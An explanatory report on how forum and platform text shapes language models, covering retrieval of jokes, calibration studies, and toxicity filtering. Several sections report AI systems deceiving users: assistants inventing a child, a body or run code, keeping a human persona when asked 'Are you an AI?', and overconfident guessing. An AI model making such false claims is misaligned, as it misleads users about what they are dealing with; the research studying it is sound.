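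The joke in the glue incident reached the model's answer through retrieval (a search made while answering), so the incident would have been possible even if the model had never trained on a Reddit comment. People nevertheless often cite it as an example of the effects of training models on Reddit.

Retrieval may also make sarcasm harder to recognise. During training, a joke about glue is one comment among thousands about pizza, most of which recommend edible ingredients. In a search summary, it may be one of only a few passages the model is given, without the replies that treat it as a joke. Training on more forum conversation could even help a model recognise sarcasm, although the incident provides no evidence either way.

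Google's head of search, Liz Reid, responded that forums can provide useful first-hand information but also bad advice. The company limited the summaries' use of satire and humour, and of user-written content where it might mislead people. These changes controlled what the model received and didn't require new training.

### Claims of human experience

Gros and colleagues measured how often ordinary conversation contains statements that a machine could not truthfully make. For *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022), they took about 100 replies from each of nine sources. They showed each reply to crowdworkers as the words of either a humanoid robot or a chatbot, and asked whether the machine could truthfully say it. These are approximate results for most of the sources:

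| Source of the replies | Judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |
| Crowdworkers acting as sympathetic listeners | 10% |
| Crowdworkers discussing Wikipedia articles | 14% |
| Reddit | 20% |
| Crowdworkers making small talk | 30% |
| BlenderBot | 33% |
| Personal details invented for small talk | 50% |

The small talk that crowdworkers wrote for training chatbots contained more claims that would be impossible for a machine than Reddit conversations did, probably because the researchers who commissioned it had given the crowdworkers characters with jobs, families and hobbies. Similar conversations made BlenderBot less offensive, but they may also have taught it to invent a human life for itself.

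The ratings are rough, because reviewers often disagreed with one another and many could not clearly explain their judgements. Some considered it impossible for any machine to have preferences or feelings, which is more debatable than the claim that a machine cannot have eaten lunch. The researchers also excluded long replies, so the Reddit figure applies only to short ones.

In 2022, telling GPT-3 that it was an AI didn't always stop it from giving replies that were impossible for a machine. Gros and colleagues gave it a prompt that introduced it as an AI assistant, then had it answer remarks that had tended to draw such replies. About 17% of its answers were still impossible for a machine (margin of error 8% to 25%). They found no clear difference between models with about 1 billion and 175 billion parameters.

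In a widely reported case from April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group asked whether anyone had experience of New York City's programmes for children who are both gifted and disabled. Meta's AI assistant replied that it had such a child, who attended a particular public school. According to 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*, the assistant later apologised and said that it had no "personal experiences or children". Discover describes a similar case near Boston, where the assistant offered a nonexistent camera and air conditioner in a group for giving away unwanted items.

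A model predicting the next comment in the thread would produce replies like these two. Someone who asks whether "anyone here" has experience is addressing other parents, so the most likely useful reply begins with a parent describing their child. Meta trains its models on public Facebook posts, which contain many such replies. However, parents also write like this on other websites and in magazines, and Meta has not published an analysis of what caused the answer. Placing an assistant in a thread meant for people was a mistake whatever its training data contained.

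### What post-training has and hasn't fixed

Developers now teach assistants to identify themselves as AI, and this largely works when someone asks directly under ordinary instructions, but less well for claims made in passing. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the human personas that models learn in pretraining, which could come from any kind of human writing.

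Researchers may miss a model's false claims about having a human life if they test only direct questions about its identity. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) and *RealityTest* (2026) both sort answers about identity into clear admissions of being an AI, claims to be human, and ambiguous replies. A model could admit to being an AI every time it is asked and still tell a parent that it has a child too.

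Longer conversations can reveal humanlike behaviour that a single reply would miss. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, had a simulated user hold 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants from 2024. They looked for 14 humanlike behaviours, including claims to have a body or a personal history. For most of these behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the assistant's first reply. When a user described feeling anxious at parties, one assistant said it found it helpful to arrive early and step outside if things became overwhelming. Warmth towards the user was much more common than invented experience, though, and newer models have since replaced all four assistants.

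Developers who build products on these models can also instruct them to pose as people. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to maintain a human persona. They put five challenges, such as "Are you an AI?", to each model 20 times. No model said it was an AI in any of the 300 replies. The replies were clearly deceptive, but the models were following an instruction, so the result reveals little about what they had learned from training on conversation.

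Telling a model to play a role can lead it to make false claims, even if the instruction doesn't ask for deception. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports that some models given a professional role, such as neurosurgeon, described attending medical school and completing a residency when asked how they had gained their knowledge. The same models readily said they were AI when given neutral instructions. Telling a model in the neurosurgeon role to be honest helped much less than explicitly allowing it to describe itself truthfully, perhaps because it could follow the general instruction by answering as an honest surgeon would.

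## Calibration and the tone of confidence

Even a model that never lies can mislead people by sounding surer than it should. A language model has two kinds of confidence, and either can be badly calibrated. One is the probability it assigns to an answer, which users rarely see. The other is the confidence it expresses in words such as "definitely" or "I'm not sure, but". The two can differ. A model might give an answer a probability of only 55% and still introduce it with "definitely", because many people write that way.

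### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, for example 0% to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over the groups m,

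where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

To measure calibration from wording, researchers have to assign numbers to phrases. In an invented example, half of a chatbot's answers sound sure, scored as 0.9 confidence, and half sound unsure, scored as 0.6. If the sure answers are right 60% of the time and the unsure ones 55%, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. The chatbot's tone is also a poor guide to accuracy, since the answers that sound sure are right only 5 percentage points more often.

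Readers could not tell from the error alone that the tone is uninformative. If the sure answers were right 80% of the time and the unsure ones 35%, the error would still be 0.175 and the overall accuracy would still be 57.5%, but the tone would be a useful guide to which answers were right. A chatbot that claimed to be 57.5% sure of every answer would have an error of zero, even though its tone would not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

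### BlenderBot's trivia answers

The most direct evidence about a chatbot trained on platform conversation dates from 2020. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues studied BlenderBot, the Facebook chatbot pretrained on Reddit. Asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone was heavier, it chose feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

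The researchers asked a version with 2.7 billion parameters thousands of trivia questions, without letting it look anything up. Three people labelled each of 5,000 answers for confidence and correctness. The confidence labels were admitting ignorance, expressing doubt and sounding confident. The correctness labels were absurd, wrong, right with false details added, and simply right. A separate label covered replies that ignored the question. The researchers later reduced correctness to right or wrong, and on a smaller set all three people agreed about that 94% of the time. They all agreed about confidence only 44% of the time, partly because many answers began with "I don't know, but" and then stated something anyway.

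BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the questions correctly. It sounded confident in 29% of its answers, but only about 14% of those were right. These figures imply that about 1% of its other answers were right, so its confident answers were still more likely to be correct.

To fix this, Mielke and colleagues first trained a calibrator, a small network that used BlenderBot's internal activity to estimate the chance that its answer was right. They then fine-tuned BlenderBot to respond to control tokens, markers in its input that set the tone of its answer. If the calibrator put the chance above 37.5%, the system added a token for a confident tone, and otherwise it added one for a doubtful tone. A second round of fine-tuning taught the chatbot to change its tone without changing its answer. The original BlenderBot had stated that a garron, a small horse, was a type of lizard. The repaired version wrote,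 "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

The researchers compared the two versions on 3,793 questions:

| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that sounded confident | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of those that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 4.8% | 5.1% |

After the repair, the chatbot's confident answers were nearly three times as likely to be right, but it gave very few of them. The number of answers that were both confident and right fell from about 145 to 28, so the repair also added doubt to most of the correct answers the chatbot had previously given with confidence.

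The calibrator had an expected calibration error of only 0.018, but when a chatbot is right 5% of the time, an estimate of 5% for every answer would also have an error close to zero. A calibrator that used only the question did about as well, and so did a separate language model without access to BlenderBot's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that BlenderBot could detect when it didn't know an answer. Both may simply have learned which questions were hard, such as those beginning with "Who" or "Which".

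### Reddit, model size or tuning

Every version of BlenderBot in the study had the same Reddit pretraining, so the study doesn't show that Reddit made the chatbot overconfident. The overconfidence has at least three other possible causes.

The model was overconfident partly because only 5% of its answers were correct. To be well calibrated, it would have had to express doubt about almost everything. A more accurate model could write in exactly the same tone and be much less overconfident. A version of BlenderBot with 9.4 billion parameters was more accurate, but still answered only 8.5% of a validation set correctly.

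The later tuning on crowdworkers' conversations may also have contributed. Removing that tuning and a minimum answer length together raised accuracy from 5.0% to 6.9%. Mielke and colleagues do not report how these changes affected the model's tone.

The minimum length is a third possible cause. The standard settings required at least 20 tokens per answer, so BlenderBot could not stop at "I don't know", which probably led it to add unsupported claims.

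Reddit remains a plausible contributor to models' overconfidence. Readers who don't know an answer seldom reply, so a forum archive probably contains few admissions of ignorance. But Mielke and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people routinely overestimate their accuracy on general knowledge questions, so a model could learn overconfidence from many other kinds of writing too.

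### Words of certainty in prompts and forum posts

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) tested how a model responds to other people's expressions of certainty by inserting 50 phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" and "maybe it's", between a trivia question and the model's answer. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time on average after phrases expressing doubt and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, which on one question set scored 82% after hedges such as "maybe" and 79% after assertions of certainty.

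Percentages in the prompt were also a poor guide to GPT-3's accuracy. The model correctly answered 57% of the questions in one set after the words "I'm 90% sure it's". Its accuracy tended to be lower with 100% in the prompt than with 90%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large collection of training text. They counted certain phrases in its posts from Stack Exchange. The table shows how often the phrases occurred per million words:

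| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt ("I think", "it could be" and three others) | 222 | 436 |
| Certainty (seven phrases, including "I know") | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" alone | 245 | 69 |
| The other six phrases of certainty | 34 | 35 |

The phrases of doubt were about twice as common in answers as in questions, and the phrases of certainty were less than half as common. The researchers suggest that words of certainty make a prompt look more like a question, so a correct answer is less likely to follow. This is possible, but the whole difference in certainty comes from "I know". People who ask for help often list what they already know, which is weak evidence of how sure they are of an answer. The other phrases of certainty, including "I'm sure" and "it must be", were equally common in questions and answers.

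The literal meaning of words that express confidence or doubt can also be misleading. In a sample of 100 answers containing "I think", 25 used it to give instructions or corrections politely. In a sample of 100 posts containing "100%", only 3 expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Training on these posts would give a model little basis for treating "100%" as a probability.

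The counts weaken the assumption that forum text always teaches overconfidence, since the people answering hedged often. However, Stack Exchange hosts mostly technical questions and has strict rules about answers, so it may not be typical of forums. Zhou and colleagues did not count the phrases on Reddit or X, or retrain a model to test their explanation.

### Why predicting overconfident writers can still produce calibrated probabilities

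A model can learn sensible probabilities from disagreement among people who never express doubt. Suppose 100 forum users answer the same question with complete certainty, and 70 of them give one answer while 30 give another. If the model assigns 90% to the more common answer, its average penalty in pretraining (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each user's answer) is 0.76. If it assigns 70%, the penalty falls to 0.61, the lowest possible value, so pretraining pushes the model toward 70%.

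The probabilities a language model learns from its training text reflect what people write, including myths, so they match the model's accuracy only on questions that the text usually answers correctly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general version of the argument. Take all the texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. If L is the average penalty, then

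δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1

equals the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and how often such texts really occur. If δ isn't zero, a slight change in s would reduce the penalty, so training still has an easy improvement to make. A well-trained base model should therefore have a small δ.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extends to answers that a model can phrase in many ways. They had models answer each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. They became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, perhaps because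 they could not predict their final answer before working it out.

Pretraining teaches a model how sure people sound, but their confidence reflects their own knowledge, which may differ from what the model has learned. A doctor on a forum may correctly write "it's definitely shingles", but a model that has learned the doctor's style without the medicine could name the wrong disease just as confidently. This could happen even if every person in the training data were perfectly calibrated, so removing overconfident posts would not fully solve the problem.

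A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated base model must invent some facts even if its training data is accurate. This applies to facts that follow no pattern and tend to appear only once in training. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Replacing forum posts with more reliable text would not remove this source of error.

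### How post-training spoils calibration

Reinforcement learning rewards an answer for being right or for pleasing someone, and this removes the penalty that kept the model's probabilities accurate. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it earns a reward 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it earns a reward 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

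The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Two charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested the post-trained versions with and without the usual chat format. The table shows the expected calibration error of the probabilities:

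| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration appeared even with a plain prompt, so the chat format was only a minor cause.

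It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model and found that preference tuning did significant damage, while instruction tuning alone did much less. That fits the theory, because instruction tuning uses the same objective as pretraining. But *BaseCal* (2026) cites research that found overconfidence after instruction tuning as well. The six models in the table had been through several kinds of post-training, so their results can't show which kind is responsible.

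*SupportCal* (2026) describes a method that uses a base model's probabilities to correct those of the assistant trained from it, on the grounds that the base model is often better calibrated. For Qwen3 models, however, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that base-model probabilities were a poor guide to whether the assistant was right. Asking the assistant the same question several times and checking how often its answers agreed worked better.

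Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also had the models state their confidence in each of the four answers as a percentage. The average error was about 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the assistants. Three of the four answers were always wrong, so a model that tended to approve any answer it was shown would do very badly. Base models are also not trained to follow such requests. Still, these base models had good probabilities but could not state them when asked.

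The assistants were also more confident in an answer when the prompt attributed it to them than when the prompt attributed it to the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence. Simple deference to users would have produced the opposite result.

Two kinds of reward may encourage a confident tone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and others that the reward models used in post-training often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Developers also want high scores on benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular ones marked answers only as right or wrong. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a mistake loses 9 points and a correct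 answer earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training will keep damaging calibration until developers routinely measure it.

### Which kind of calibration platform text could affect

Platform text is more likely to affect how sure a model sounds than how well its probabilities match its accuracy. Pretraining corrects badly calibrated probabilities whatever the writers' tone, but it doesn't correct a tone that doesn't fit what the model knows. Platform text could make a model sound more or less sure, since viral posts would probably teach it to hedge less than careful forum answers would.

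The choice of pretraining text can influence the probabilities a model assigns. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained small models on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference material, then checked whether the models were more confident on the tests where they were more accurate. On tests of logical inference, choosing educational web pages over general ones lowered the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.68 to −0.12 in models with 240 million parameters, but raised it slightly in models with a billion. None of the comparisons isolated the effect of platform conversation, and a result that reverses with size is a poor basis for predictions about much larger models.

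*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compares how billion-parameter models rate the severity of distress in people's posts. A model trained without Reddit rated far too many posts as mild, and its F1 score was 0.129 lower than that of a model trained on the full mixture. Removing computer code lowered the score more, by 0.171. The paper calls the skewed ratings a calibration problem, but this concerns how a model uses a severity scale, not how confident it is in an answer.

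Some evidence also suggests that models learn confident wording separately from the facts. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked open models how likely their trivia answers were to be right, then estimated which training examples had most influenced the stated figure. In OLMo 2 13B, examples containing similar language about confidence tended to have more influence than examples about the subject of the question. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the reverse was true. Such estimates are noisy, and the researchers did not compare forums with other sources.

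In a finished assistant, post-training and instructions can easily override whatever tone the model learned from forums. Mielke and colleagues changed BlenderBot's tone with examples based on 25,000 trivia questions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that assistants available in 2023 expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers to multiple-choice questions. The share rose to 65% when the researchers asked for such expressions.

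## What filtering out toxic or low-quality text does

If insults and careless claims in training text could affect a model's character, the obvious remedy is to remove them before training. Many developers do some of this filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other harmful text from the pretraining data and then giving the model separate safety training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, notes that several leading developers have mentioned removing harmful text, but that none has said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the results. Most of what outsiders know comes from experiments on small models.

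### How the filters score text

A toxicity filter picks out text to remove, while a quality filter picks out text to keep. The simplest toxicity filters use lists of banned websites or words. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that banning websites may remove a lot of pornography but doesn't directly address insults elsewhere on the web. Other filters use a classifier to score each document, and the developer discards everything on the wrong side of a cutoff.

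Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, studied a widely used toxicity classifier and a widely used quality classifier, neither of which checks whether a document is true. For toxicity they used Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on forum comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. It scores each document from 0 to 1, where 1 means very likely to be toxic. For quality they used the classifier that Google had used for PaLM, which scores documents by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

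How much text a toxicity filter removes depends heavily on the cutoff. Perspective's documentation recommends cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. In C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, a cutoff of 0.9 removes 5% of the data and a cutoff of 0.3 removes 39%. Two developers could therefore filter out toxic text with the same tool and end up with very different corpora.

Quality and toxicity filters can remove different documents. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had better quality scores than less toxic ones, partly because of books, which contain the well-edited sentences the quality classifier favours but also more swearing and sex than any other source they examined. Medical papers, other academic writing and computer code rarely contain insults, but they scored low on quality because they look unlike the classifier's examples of good text. On a forum,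 a quality filter could keep a carefully punctuated sneer and remove a kind reply full of abbreviations, while a toxicity filter could do the opposite.

The documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were also 2.5 times as long as the average. A long page has more room for an offensive passage, and a filter that discards whole documents removes the rest of the page too.

### The effect on 1.5-billion-parameter models

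Longpre and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of C4. They fine-tuned each model in the same way for each test, so any consistent differences should come from pretraining. The table compares the models' average question-answering performance with that of a model trained on unfiltered text. It includes results for "inverse" filters, which remove the text that a normal filter would be most certain to keep.

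| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |
| Low-quality text, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Low-quality text, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7% |
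| The highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |

Stricter toxicity filters made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Models trained without the least toxic text were the best at recognising toxicity. The researchers acknowledge that the loss in question answering may come from having less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the strictest quality filter removed even more data without lowering the average score.

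The reduction in toxic output is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the models' output. A model trained without the words Perspective flags will probably use fewer of them, even if it can still be hostile in politer language. The tests also didn't measure whether the models agreed with hostile comments.

Quality filters improved the models' performance on most kinds of question answering, though not on questions about books, and improved their recognition of toxicity by about 2%. But the filters also made the models' output more toxic. This may be partly because they favour text resembling books, which contains a lot of swearing. That can't fully explain the result, because output also became more toxic when the researchers removed the highest-quality text.

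A developer who uses only a quality filter therefore has no reason to expect a more polite model. The researchers' survey of well-known models lists a quality filter for PaLM but no toxicity filter, so toxicity filtering probably isn't why PaLM wrote less toxic text than OPT. They also tested removing whole sources, which has more to do with mixture weights than filters.

These models date from 2023 and were not post-trained to be assistants. The experiment is good evidence of what filters do to a base model, but it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain in a chatbot.

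### Filtering Reddit conversations

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes an older experiment that compared two ways of removing offensive text from forum conversation. The researchers trained 400-million-parameter models from scratch on filtered versions of the Reddit comments Facebook had used to train BlenderBot.

One filter dropped a training example if a classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it, and kept 70% of the data. The other dropped everything written by anyone who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, and kept only 30%.

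The researchers then had the models reply to Reddit threads. A classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from the unfiltered model, 5.8% from the model trained with the comment filter and 11.1% from the model trained with the author filter. The author filter removed more than twice as much text as the comment filter but reduced flagged replies by less than half as much. Xu and colleagues suggest that many people who are usually inoffensive sometimes write something toxic, so the author filter leaves those comments in the data. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that Reddit accounts that had posted severe abuse also wrote a great deal of harmless text.

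Neither filter made the models noticeably worse at predicting replies in ordinary small talk. After tuning on polite conversations between crowdworkers, the two filtered models had similar shares of replies flagged, 6.8% and 6.4%. The researchers reported no unfiltered model of the same size with the same tuning, so the experiment can't show whether filtering still mattered after tuning.

Xu and colleagues also warn that a model trained without offensive language may respond poorly to it. Chatbots of the time often copied phrases from the user's message, so a model trained without any replies to insults might repeat them. As an alternative, the researchers kept some offensive examples but replaced the replies with a change of subject, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding.

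They tested this method on conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Human judges found 55% of the standard BlenderBot's replies acceptable, compared with 78% for the best version trained to change the subject. A separate classifier that checked messages during the conversation did better, at 94%. They did not run this test on the filtered models, so the warning about those models is plausible but untested here.

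### Adding 4chan on purpose

A base model's toxicity matters less if post-training can remove it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text in pretraining could make toxicity easier to remove. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4. They added posts from the 4chan board used to train GPT-4chan, in proportions from 0% to 25%, which brought the total to between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points.

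The argument behind the experiment concerns how models represent concepts. Like the persona vectors described earlier, a concept such as toxicity can correspond to a direction in a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

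where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to every other concept, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

If toxicity had an entanglement of 0.8 with medical slang, pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units along the direction for medical slang, which could damage its answers about medicine. With an entanglement of 0.3, it would move only 3 units along that direction. Toxicity should therefore be easier to remove without affecting other features if its direction overlaps less with theirs.

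A toy experiment supported the idea that more examples reduce entanglement. The researchers trained a tiny model to represent 12 features in 4 dimensions. However the model arranges them, the largest overlap between features must be at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Features with plenty of examples had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Rare features were more entangled, but became less so as the researchers added examples of them.

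Li and colleagues tested for entanglement more indirectly in the OLMo models. For each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's activity whether a statement was toxic. In the model trained with 25% 4chan data, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average than in the model trained with none. More of them were also highly accurate, which matters more for the argument. Better detection is consistent with reduced entanglement but doesn't measure it directly.

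The researchers then tried to reduce toxicity. They instructed some models to be respectful, gave others instruction tuning or preference tuning, and steered others by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100 on two tests. ToxiGen contains statements about minorities and other groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished web passages meant to draw toxic continuations. The table compares the model without 4chan posts to the one with 10%. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means worse prediction.

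| Treatment | ToxiGen: none / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: none / 10% 4chan | Loss: none / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
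| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic on both tests than the model trained without it, but after every treatment it was less toxic. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose beyond that, though it stayed below that of the steered model without 4chan. With preference tuning, 10% and 15% worked about equally well.

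Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other model, which led to almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). How much 4chan posts help with steering therefore depends partly on the test.

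Preference tuning offers more convincing evidence, because it barely changed the loss and the 4chan model did much better on both tests. It is also closer to what developers do. With instruction tuning, the advantage was only about two points on each test.

Li and colleagues also searched automatically for prompts that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with it.

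The experiment seriously challenges the assumption that cleaner pretraining text always leads to a more polite assistant. But the models were small, and the best share of toxic text for a model trained on trillions of tokens could be very different from 10%. The researchers say that developers should determine it by experiment. They studied only toxicity, so the results don't show that training on flattery would make sycophancy easier to remove, or that training on falsehoods would improve honesty.

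The experiment also lacked a control model trained on the web pages plus the same amount of polite forum discussion. The models with 4chan posts were trained on more text in total, and much more conversation, than the model trained only on web pages. Without that control, the results don't show whether toxic posts were necessary or whether any conversation would have helped.

### Unfiltered text at high compute

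Another argument against filtering is that large models can learn something even from poor text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared an unfiltered random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. The filters selected for English, removed repetitive pages, required common words such as "the", or combined several such rules. The strictest also used the DCLM quality classifier, which favours pages that resemble popular Reddit explanations, and kept only 2.1% of the text.

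The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version, with many passes over the same text. Small models did better with filtered text. In models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. Some models even benefited from extra web pages with their words shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

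The larger the body of text, the more computing power it takes before filters stop helping. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed text from a standard filter after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but with 10 billion tokens this took about ten passes. Extrapolating to a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, so the result is not a reason for today's developers to abandon filtering.

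The researchers also give a simplified mathematical model that may explain why size matters. It treats the training data as a set of separate tasks, some useful and some not. The lowest possible error for a model that can represent r patterns is

error = noise + Σ σⱼ², summed over the patterns j beyond the first r,

where σⱼ measures the importance of pattern j. A small model has to leave some patterns out, so junk can displace something useful. Once the model can represent all of them, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm.

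This explanation assumes that the input always indicates which task the model faces. In the experiment with shuffled pages, the models trained on those pages lost their advantage at the first word of a document, where nothing indicates whether the page is normal or shuffled. Similarly, a large model might keep abusive threads separate from everything else, yet still show their influence when a prompt gives little sign of what kind of text it belongs to.

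The study doesn't test that possibility. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on web pages and educational text, and performance on standard benchmarks. Their models had no post-training, and none of the five filters was a toxicity classifier. A model could predict textbooks well and still insult people, so the results are strong evidence about capability but almost no evidence about character.

They also have limited relevance to honesty. The researchers expect plainly wrong text, such as repeated statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen, to do harm at any size. To see how common such text was, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions. For the average astronomy question, they found 2.03 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. This is reassuring for astronomy questions, but popular myths are a harder case because most people who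 write about them may believe them.

### Whose writing the filters remove

Toxicity filters also make mistakes that affect some groups of writers more than others. Toxicity classifiers tend to rate African American English as more toxic than it is, a bias that *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) also describes. A filter built on such a classifier can therefore remove friendly conversation because of its dialect.

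Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open collections of training text for African American English. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general collections, and only 0.0009% in one restricted to educational pages. C4 exists in versions with and without a filter that drops any page containing a banned word. By their count, that filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those identified as African American English.

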